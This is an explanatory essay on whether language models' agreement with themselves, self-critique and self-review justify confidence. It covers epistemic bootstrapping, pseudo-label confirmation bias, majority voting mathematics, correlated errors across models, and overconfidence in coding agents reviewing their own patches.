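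It is harder to establish whether language models double count when they reread their own work. DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash revise their answers ten times. Without outside feedback, revisions changed 55% less text in the later rounds than in the early ones, while accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or declined slightly. A single check at the third round, such as a calculation, made the next revision larger again. The study fits the critics' account but supports it only weakly. The models are small and dated, DeVilling measured changes in wording rather than in confidence, and a model that had found the right answer would also stop rewriting it.

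### The driver and the fuel gauge

Since 2000, philosophers have argued about Jonathan Vogel's example of a driver, Roxanne, who makes the same mistake. She believes whatever her fuel gauge reads, although she has never checked it and has no reason to think it is reliable. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, spreads the example over ten days. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so Roxanne believes that the tank is full. She compares this belief with the reading and infers that the gauge was right. The next day it reads a quarter full, and she infers in the same way that it was right again. After ten days she concludes from the gauge's apparently perfect record that it is reliable, even though a broken gauge would have produced the same record.

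This reasoning is known as bootstrapping. Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge, eyesight and logic are all reliable, so every step appears justified under the theory. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends to any theory in which a source can justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think the source reliable. The obvious remedy is to require that reason in advance, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* recounts, James Van Cleve replied that this leads to scepticism. People could not trust their eyes until they had checked them, and they would have nothing trustworthy to check them with.

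Several philosophers have therefore looked for a fault in Roxanne's reasoning that ordinary perception doesn't share. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, objects that her investigation could not have counted against her conclusion. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if a person has no justification for a claim beforehand, knows that the investigation won't count against it, and knows that it will justify the claim if the claim is true. His example is a king who wonders whether his jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, and to invent convincing ones if he has none. The stories can't settle the question, even if they are true, because the king would have heard similar ones in either case. The martingale property leads to the same conclusion for degrees of confidence, since it implies that if no possible result can lower confidence, none can raise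 it.

Jonathan Weisberg proposes banning inferences in which an intermediate conclusion supports the final one more strongly than the original evidence did. Gauge readings alone are no evidence that the gauge is accurate. Comparing them with the fuel levels would help, but Roxanne got those levels from the gauge. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, reply that a complete ban is too strong and that modest restrictions on this kind of reasoning are enough.

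Barnett thinks the mistake comes earlier, on the first morning, when Roxanne trusts an unchecked gauge. He argues that anyone who places it later must give up a principle about justification. If they grant that she is justified in believing the tank is full, but not that the gauge was right that day, they must deny that people always have justification for what plainly follows from their justified beliefs. If they grant that she is justified in believing the gauge went ten days without an error, but not that it is reliable, they must reject a similar principle about strong inductive arguments. On his view, an unverified source is no better a guide to the fuel level than to its own accuracy. He defends this view only in a qualified form, and he still has to answer Van Cleve's worry about scepticism.

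These replies lead to different verdicts on self-revision. By Barnett's standard, a developer who has never checked a model's confidence on some kind of question should not use it to choose answers there, let alone to show that the choices were good. By Titelbaum's, the verdict depends on the loop. Sampling more answers is a fair test of the first one, because the new answers may disagree with it. But a developer who trains a model on its own answers and then measures how often it agrees with them is in the king's position, because agreement will rise whether the answers were right or wrong.

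Roxanne could test her fuel gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. Titelbaum points out that philosophers have said very little about what makes such a check independent. A second language model may not be an independent check on the first, because two models that learned from similar text may have learned the same errors.

### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

Machine-learning researchers ran into the problem in a practical form when they had a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), trained classifiers to fit the labels they had while also keeping the entropy of their predictions on unlabelled examples low. The training loss has the form

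$$\text{loss} = \text{error on labelled examples} + \lambda \times \text{entropy on unlabelled examples}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. This rewards confidence whether or not it is correct. The justification is an assumption about the data: if the classes form separate clusters, few examples lie between them, and a good classifier should rarely be unsure.

Dong-Hyun Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013) made the procedure simpler. A neural network predicts a class for each unlabelled image and is then trained as if the most probable class were the true one. Lee gave these labels little weight at first and increased it gradually, so that the network's poor early guesses did less damage. He also argued that the method has in effect the same aim as entropy minimisation.

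When a network trains on its own predictions, each step reinforces the class it chose, whether or not the choice was right. If the network gives that class a probability $p$, the step raises the class's raw score in proportion to $1-p$. When the network wrongly puts an image in a class with 55% probability, the step raises the wrong class's score in proportion to 0.45, and on the next round the mistake looks more like a confident, correct prediction. A filter that keeps only confident predictions may then let it through. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), Eric Arazo and colleagues found that networks trained this way overfit to their own wrong labels, an effect they called confirmation bias. Blending pairs of images together with their labels reduced the effect, as did including some examples with real labels in every training batch.

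Pseudo-labelling still often works. Similar images affect the same weights, so correct labels on most images of a cat can outweigh a wrong label on one of them. The method also gets outside information from real labels and from unlabelled photographs, which reflect how the world's images cluster, so it isn't a closed loop. A language model that writes its own questions and then trains on its own answers has neither source, so the early successes of pseudo-labelling are only partial evidence that this kind of training works.

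### Where the two cases meet

The data processing inequality is compatible with the case for thinking because the two concern different quantities. The inequality limits mutual information, which measures what a reasoner with unlimited computation could extract. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) accepts that processing can't create information about the outside world, and adds that more computation can still improve access to existing information.

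Yilun Xu, Shengjia Zhao and colleagues had given this idea a precise form in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (2020). They define information relative to a set $\mathcal V$ of predictors that someone is actually able to use. The usable information that $X$ carries about a right answer $W$ is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to W) = H_{\mathcal V}(W) - H_{\mathcal V}(W \mid X), \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(W \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f[X](W)\big]$$

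$H_{\mathcal V}(W \mid X)$ is the lowest average surprise that a predictor in $\mathcal V$ can achieve after seeing $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(W)$ is the lowest achievable without seeing $X$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, the difference $H_{\mathcal V}(W) - H_{\mathcal V}(W \mid X)$ is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ is limited, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can increase the information a predictor can use.

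In the multiplication example, a reader who can't multiply sees 101 equally likely products, which is 4.6 nats of uncertainty, and reading "387 × 46" doesn't reduce it. If someone works out the problem and writes down a result that is right 80% of the time, the reader can give that result a probability of 0.8, which cuts the uncertainty to 1.4 nats. The working has given this reader 3.2 nats of usable information, though an unlimited reasoner would learn nothing new from it.

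How much the inequality constrains a loop therefore depends on the kind of question. In arithmetic or pure mathematics, the question already determines the answer, so the inequality sets no useful limit and the only difficulty is computing it. Reflection cannot, however, supply the birth year of someone who left no trace in the training data. Many questions fall in between, with answers that follow from facts scattered across the data that the model has never put together.

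Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, report a training run that looks like a loop using up its accessible information. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with R-Zero, a method in which one copy of a model writes problems and another answers each of them several times. The most frequent answer counts as correct. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose until the fourth of 15 rounds, levelled off, and began to decline around the ninth. They also fitted a small language model to each round's text and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's text. This measure of novelty had fallen to about zero by the third round. They report the same pattern for five other methods. The early gain counts against the claim that closed loops produce only certainty, while the later decline shows that a loop can continue after it has stopped helping.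 However, new mistakes would also raise the novelty measure, because it doesn't test whether the text is true.

Defenders and critics can accept all of this mathematics and still disagree about a real loop, because the answer also depends on facts about models that only experiments can establish. Much depends on how many errors a model's samples have in common. As in the multiplication example, matching answers justify near-certainty only if their errors are independent. The value of self-criticism depends on whether a model checks answers better than it produces them. If it can't tell a sound argument from a plausible one, another round of criticism gives it little information it can use.

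Training a model on its own outputs makes the loop's choices permanent. A model trained on exact samples of its output should stay the same on average, so the effect depends on which samples the loop keeps and rewards, and on what happens to the rarer answers it discards. Both sides agree that an outside check can add information the model lacks. How much it adds depends on how often the check is wrong, and on whether it tends to be wrong about the same answers as the model.

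## Whether agreement among a model's own answers shows they are right

Self-consistency is the simplest self-revision loop. The model answers the same question several times, without critiquing its answers or changing its weights. Many users treat the share of matching answers as a confidence score, and some training methods reward a model for matching its own majority answer. Both uses assume that a model's wrong answers agree with each other less than its right answers do.

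### What voting adds

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method. They showed a model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning before answering. They then sampled 40 responses to each question, with enough randomness for the reasoning to vary, and took the final answer from each. The method ignores the reasoning and keeps the most frequent answer:

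$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer in response $i$, $m$ is the number of responses, and the bracketed term is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The team reasoned that a hard problem usually has several valid ways to reach its one right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers.

In early tests, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. On a set of difficult school science questions, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 88.7%.

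Newer models make fewer errors for a vote among their own answers to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that the gains level off after a few samples and that accuracy sometimes falls at high sample counts. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) had open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answer 1,171 problems eight times each. On the competition problems in MATH-500, voting added 1.1 percentage points for models that reason at length before answering and 3.5 points for the others. But the reasoning models were already right about 95% of the time, and voting closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score for both groups. On the four other tests, it closed 16% of the gap for the reasoning models and 9% for the others. The leading systems of late 2026 are much stronger than these models, so voting probably adds even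 less on tests where they already get nearly every answer right.

Althoubi also used a switch in the Qwen3 models that turns reasoning on or off without changing the weights. In all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five tests), two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. The pattern held when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. Reasoning made mistakes rarer but more alike, which is a problem for a method that relies on wrong answers differing from each other.

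### The mathematics of a vote

Suppose each of $n$ answers to a yes-or-no question is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and $n$ is odd. The majority is right with probability

$$P_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

This calculation underlies the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. As the jury grows, the sum approaches 1 if $p$ is above one half and 0 if $p$ is below one half. The table applies the formula to four sets of questions.

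| Samples | Right 60% of the time on every question | Right 40% of the time on every question | Always wrong on a fifth, right 75% of the time on the rest | Right 85% of the time on half, 40% on half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 63% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 72% | 65% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 80% | 51% |

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can work even for a model that is right only 30% of the time, provided its mistakes are spread over many different answers. If seven wrong answers have a probability of 10% each, the right answer is the most likely one, and a large enough vote will pick it. If a single wrong answer has a probability of 40%, a large vote will almost always pick that answer, and a single sample would be right more often.

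The mixed set in the last column shows how accuracy can rise and then fall as samples are added. The first few votes raise accuracy a lot on the easy half and lower it by less on the hard half. After that, the easy half has little left to gain, while accuracy on the hard half keeps falling. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) identified this mixture of easy and hard questions as the reason more calls to a model can lower accuracy.

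### More samples find the model's favourite answer

Repeated samples are independent draws from the same distribution, the model's own spread of answers to the question. Counting them therefore estimates which answer the model gives most often. More samples make that estimate more reliable, but once the most common answer is clear, they add no further evidence about whether it is true.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, turn the estimate into a guarantee. Their procedure keeps sampling until the leading answer is far enough ahead of the runner-up, and of all other answers combined, that luck is an unlikely explanation. The user chooses an acceptable chance of error $\varepsilon$. The answer returned is then the model's most probable answer, or mode, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The number of samples needed is roughly

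$$N \approx \frac{2(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the model's two leading answers. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, a split of 60% to 40% takes about 150 samples, and a split of 51% to 49% takes about 15,000. A model that repeats a misconception 99% of the time, and gives the right answer otherwise, would get its certificate after about six.

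The certificate shows that an answer is the model's most likely one, not that it is correct. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan present it as a measure of reliability for cases where nobody can check the answer, and it does rule out one kind of error, where an unlucky sample favors an answer the model doesn't usually give. They also found that the top answer's lead tended to be narrower on harder MATH-500 problems. A narrow lead is therefore a useful warning, but the model may still have a misconception when the lead is wide.

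The table's third set of questions shows how a shared misconception limits majority voting. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On 20 of them, it has picked up a common misconception and gives the same wrong answer every time. On the other 80, each sample is right 75% of the time. Averaged over all 100 questions, a sample is right 60% of the time. A majority vote of 101 samples per question gets 80% of the questions right, and more samples would not help because the vote is always wrong on the other 20. If every question were equally hard, with each sample right 60% of the time, the same vote would reach 98%.

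Unanimity is even more misleading. If every answer had an independent 60% chance of being right, five matching answers would be right 88% of the time. In this example they are right 49% of the time, because the 20 misconceptions always produce a unanimous vote and the other questions do so only about a quarter of the time. With very many samples, the vote share settles at 75% on the questions the model gets right and 100% on those it gets wrong, so higher agreement indicates a wrong answer. A real test also has easy questions that the model always answers correctly, and these make unanimity a better sign of correctness than it is here.

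Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how much agreement on wrong answers comes from a fixed preference of this kind. They estimated a model's preferences on each question from some of its runs, simulated independent draws from those preferences, and compared the result with a run they had held back. For five open models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. The GPT-4.1 runs came from many people who each wrote their own prompts, so the model's preferences may have shifted between runs. The comparison can't show whether GPT-4.1's lower figures come from those shifts or from a real difference between the models.

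When a model's most common answer is wrong, majority voting removes the chance that a single sample would have been right. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, counted how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A vote over 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose a little, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped on fewer questions but by a larger amount. Both models are small and the questions are very hard for them, so these frequencies don't carry over to stronger systems, but voting has the same effect on any question where a model's most common answer is wrong.

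A developer could avoid the damage by voting only when it helps. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, calculated that a perfect choice of when to vote would beat constant voting by 9% to 74% in small models, with less than a third of the computation. But a perfect choice requires knowing the correct answers. Bahuguna tried to decide when to vote using the model's own signals, agreement among eight samples and the average entropy of the text, but neither improved on voting every time.

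### How well agreement ranks answers

A vote share could still be a useful confidence score if it tended to be higher for right answers, but the evidence for this depends heavily on the type of question.

In the September 2026 trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, agreement with three extra samples was far worse than stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and its AUROC was below 0.8 for both models. All three extra samples matched four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight, including answers that named the wrong boxer and gave the wrong origin for the ambulance. Averaging agreement with stated confidence raised AUROC slightly for DeepSeek and lowered it slightly for Claude, but chance could explain both changes.

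The study began with 100 questions, and the team dropped one because its answer was in dispute. The models made so few errors that relabelling a single answer would noticeably change the proportions, and the team found that automatic marking had wrongly counted four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Claude's as errors. The study is good evidence that current models repeat some mistakes unanimously, but weak evidence of how often they do so.

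*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* has far more data, with 265,000 samples from the GPT-4.1 family. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA Diamond answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini did, but it wasn't more accurate. Some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. When the researcher shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content as before in only 56% of cases. Students collected the samples without recording which version of each model they used, but a small rerun with fixed versions again found that GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than GPT-4.1 mini did, with equal accuracy.

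Agreement predicts correctness much better on mathematics. In the Qwen3 models that Althoubi tested, its AUROC was between 0.918 and 0.956 on MATH-500, with reasoning on or off. This may be largely because an open-ended calculation can go wrong in many ways, while a trivia question often has one tempting wrong answer. Multiple-choice tests also limit how well any such score can separate right answers from wrong ones, because a lucky guess looks the same as knowledge. Gemma-3-12B's agreement had an AUROC of only 0.605 on GPQA Diamond, but Althoubi estimates that more than half of the model's right answers were guesses and that no signal from its output could have exceeded 0.735.

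Agreement can also miss a whole group of errors even when its overall AUROC is high. Althoubi describes a 2025 experiment by Hexiang Tan and colleagues, who sampled 15 answers per question and separated the mistakes a model made every time from those it made only sometimes. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning detected the occasional mistakes with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for the consistent mistakes was 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

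### Votes across different models

If one model's samples share its misconceptions, polling several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

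Correlation reduces the number of votes that a panel is really worth. If $k$ models have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth fewer than 2.6.

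The panel was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member (71.8%), and on two other sets of questions the best member did better. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, far more often than verdicts overall, but well short of the near-certainty that nine independent votes would justify. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

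The same problem occurs on questions with a fixed answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But the models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and voting could not distinguish a lone correct model from a lone mistaken one.

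*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives an upper limit of $1-\beta$ on the accuracy of any method that picks one of several models' answers, where $\beta$ is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%, so checking models two at a time would underestimate how often they all fail together. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The limit still leaves room for improvement over a single model, but Chen found that programs trained to choose the best model for each question achieved almost none of that improvement.

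Choosing a checker from a different company is common advice, and its benefit is easy to overestimate. Suppose two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors. They both accept the same false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two answers each have a 20% chance of being wrong and the correlation $\rho$ between their errors is 0.36, the chance that both are wrong is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that chance to 8.2%. Halving both error rates instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 4.2%.

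Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found about this much difference in correlation between same-family and different-family pairs. They tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, mixing families lowered the rate of shared false acceptance from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, mixing families raised the rate from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate checker usually helps more than just choosing one from another family.

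### Getting more out of the answers

Researchers have tried to improve the vote by giving some answers more weight. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes CISC, a method by Taubenfeld and colleagues that weights each answer by the model's self-assessed confidence. CISC matched or beat ordinary voting with fewer samples. But with the number of samples fixed at eight, Althoubi found no statistically significant gain in accuracy across 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain one 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right only 56.3% of the time. In 2022, Wang and colleagues had also found that weighting by probability made almost no difference, because PaLM assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong responses.

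Bahuguna's data explain part of the difficulty. When a Qwen2.5-7B sample disagreed with the majority, the model typically still gave its chosen letter odds of more than 700 million to one over the next-best letter. The reasoning had already settled the answer before the model picked a letter. Across the whole test, very confident samples were right slightly more often than the rest. But a vote chooses among samples for the same question, and within that group confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

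Another approach uses the minority answers that a plain vote discards. In Huang, Ma and colleagues' *Mirror-Consistency* (2024), the model compares each dissenting answer with the current majority, writes down what might have caused the difference, and adds it to a checklist for later attempts. With GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, this gave 86.7% accuracy, against 85.4% for ordinary voting with a similar number of calls. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the vote share fell from 0.081 to 0.039. The four models in the study are old. The method also needs some disagreement, so a misconception that the model repeats every time never reaches the checklist.

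Rewording the question might bring out disagreement that repeated sampling misses. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) tested this on four reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*. Neither rewording the question nor asking the models to state their confidence worked much better than repeating the question. They suspect that reinforcement learning has removed much of the useful variety from these models' answers. The trivia study, which used other models and a different kind of question, found a different result for stated confidence.

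Asking a related question can expose errors that repeating the same question never would. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a model that agrees when one user suggests that the flavouring MSG is safe, and also agrees when another suggests that it is harmful. Each answer might stay the same over a hundred samples, but they can't both be right. Gorbett and colleagues used such contradictions to measure the errors that models share, without needing an answer key. They asked pairs of models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake.

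After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the team found that these contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the set of questions. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. These answers are consistent, so only someone who knows the truth can tell they are wrong. Training a model to be consistent can make errors harder to detect, because the model may contradict itself less often without making fewer mistakes.

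## Whether a model can judge its own work by reflecting on it

Voting only compares finished answers, so it misses any mistake that every sample shares. Reflection could catch such a mistake, because the model reads an answer and looks for errors in it. This raises accuracy only if the model recognises enough of its wrong answers without abandoning right ones, and it justifies more confidence only if the model's verdict depends on whether the answer is right.

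### Draft, critique and rewrite

*Self-Refine* (2023) gave the loop its familiar form. It prompts one model for an answer, then for feedback on that answer, and then for a rewrite that uses the feedback. The last two steps repeat until a stopping condition is met, and the model's weights never change. In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis. The model criticizes its draft reply for containing no information about the game, then writes a more engaging one.

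*Reflexion* (2023) describes a method that looks similar but isn't a closed loop. A model attempts a task and receives a score, or just a signal of success or failure. It then writes a note about what went wrong and reads the note before its next attempt. Performance rose by 22 percentage points on household tasks in a text-based game, by 20% on questions that combine several facts, and by up to 11% on short Python programs. These gains show that a model can use feedback that it failed, which a closed loop doesn't provide.

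In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what they call intrinsic self-correction, where a model revises its reasoning without outside feedback. The models of that time struggled to do it, and sometimes their answers got worse.

Some simple arithmetic explains how revision can lower accuracy. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right before a round of revision, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the round fixes, and $b$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy afterwards is

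$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

which is an improvement only if $(1-a)f$ is larger than $ab$. Suppose a round fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. A model that starts at 60% accuracy then rises to 66%, but a model that starts at 90% falls to 84%. If the two rates never changed, both models would end up at $f/(f+b)$, or 75%, after many rounds. The better a model already is, the more carefully it has to revise. At 90% accuracy, it breaks even only if it fixes wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

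The 2023 verdict is out of date, because developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and go back over it without a separate prompt. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the written reasoning of open models and had the models continue from there. The models often recovered within the same response, sometimes without mentioning the error. Models without training in long reasoning also recovered, so Silver and colleagues suggest that such training amplifies an existing ability.

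A planted error is probably easier for a model to find than its own mistake, because the model might never have made the planted error itself. If a misconception caused the model's own mistake, the model still has that misconception when it checks its work.

Much of the apparent checking in reasoning models also just confirms what came before. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, found many such passages, often after steps that were already right. These passages typically open with "Wait", and the models tended to give their opening word a lower probability than the opening word of other reflections. Blocking "Wait" wherever its probability was low shortened the output of five open models by 8% to 19%, with almost no change in accuracy. So most of the blocked reflections were not correcting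 anything, although they may reassure a reader.

### The gap between producing and checking

Reflection can help if a model is better at recognising right answers than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measures this as the improvement a model gets from filtering its own answers. The model produces many answers and scores each one, and the researcher compares the accuracy of the answers that score well with the accuracy of them all. For a check that simply approves or rejects, the gap is

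$$\text{gap} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,u} - a$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of all the answers, $t$ the chance that the model approves a right answer and $u$ the chance that it approves a wrong one. The fraction is the accuracy of the approved answers. If a model is right 60% of the time and approves 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, the approved answers are right 75% of the time, and the gap is 15 points. If it approves 90% of both, there is no gap at all.

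The same formula gives how much an approval should raise a user's confidence in an answer. If a checker approves 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, its approval should raise that confidence from 60% to only 64%, because it approves most answers whether they are right or wrong.

The gap depends on how the model checks its work, and it does not always grow with model size. *Mind the Gap* lists results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for seven sizes of Qwen-1.5, an open model family from 2024. When the models gave a verdict straight away, the relative gap was +7.5% for the model with 7 billion parameters, −6.1% for 14 billion, −2.3% for 32 billion and +4.6% for 72 billion. A negative gap means that filtering made the answers worse. When the 14-billion-parameter model reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, its gap rose to +1.8%, so filtering helped slightly.

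A model is most likely to catch its own errors when checking is easier than answering, or at least uses different steps. It can check that 387 × 46 is 17,802 by dividing 17,802 by 46, and a slip in the multiplication is unlikely to produce a matching slip in the division. Factual recall can't be checked this way, because a model that checks who wrote a book relies on the same stored associations that produced the name. Kadavath and colleagues found that seeing several candidate names can still help, but a model that has learned the wrong name will tend to approve it.

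### The bias towards its own answers

In a reflection loop, the model judges text from its own part of the conversation, and this placement alone makes it more lenient. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open models the same questions and answers twice, placing the answer once in the model's part of the conversation and once in the user's. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be theirs. The difference averaged 15.8 percentage points when confidence was measured with P(True), 18.1 with a stated percentage and 26.8 with a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

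The team presented each of a question's four options in turn as the model's own answer, whether or not the model had chosen it, so the effect comes from the framing. Only one option can be right, so confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, it added up to between 135% and 243% when the options came from a user, and to between 198% and 315% when they appeared to be the model's own.

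If the models had mainly been deferring to users, the difference would have gone the other way. The difference was usually smaller on other tasks, averaging between 7.5 and 19.6 points on school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU without the answer options. In the MMLU test on GPT-5.2, a commercial model, it ranged from 7.6 points with P(True) to 22.2 with the verbal scale. The bias therefore isn't confined to small open models, although a result from one commercial model is weak evidence about others.

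The increase in confidence varied between answers. The model gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when they came from a user, but as much as 60% when they appeared to be its own. Such a shift can erase the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers that a reflection loop depends on.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared each model with its base version, which has learned to predict text but has had no instruction tuning. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the option letters. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but it also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131. Laying out the question as a chat added another 0.027. The combined effect varied widely, with the ECE rising from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. When the team asked for confidence explicitly, the base version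 was better calibrated for all six models on all three measures. Most of the overconfidence therefore comes from training done well before any reflection loop starts, and the loop then adds the bias towards the model's own text.

### Coding agents that review their own work

Programming is a good test of self-review because the outcome is clear. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. For each task, a coding agent wrote a patch, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the probability that the patch was correct. This reviewer could read and search the code but couldn't run it, so it had no outside check. The team also asked for estimates before work began, and tried a version of the review in which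 they told the agent to find bugs before estimating.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before starting | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
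| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

After ordinary review, the estimates were between 34 and 55 points too high. The Brier scores were 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude, all worse than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. The reviews barely separated good patches from bad ones. The 95% intervals for AUROC ran from 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and from 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. With so few successful patches, the experiment can't rule out that ordinary review carried no information.

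For all three models, estimates made before any patch existed ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made after seeing one, although the intervals overlap too much to establish a difference. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent that had only read the task gave it a 45% chance because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting. A reviewer who saw a tidy patch judged its logic sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

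Asking the reviewer to look for bugs helped. Across the three models, the share of failed patches given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. In one task, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance to a patch that added a missing field to a list. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed.

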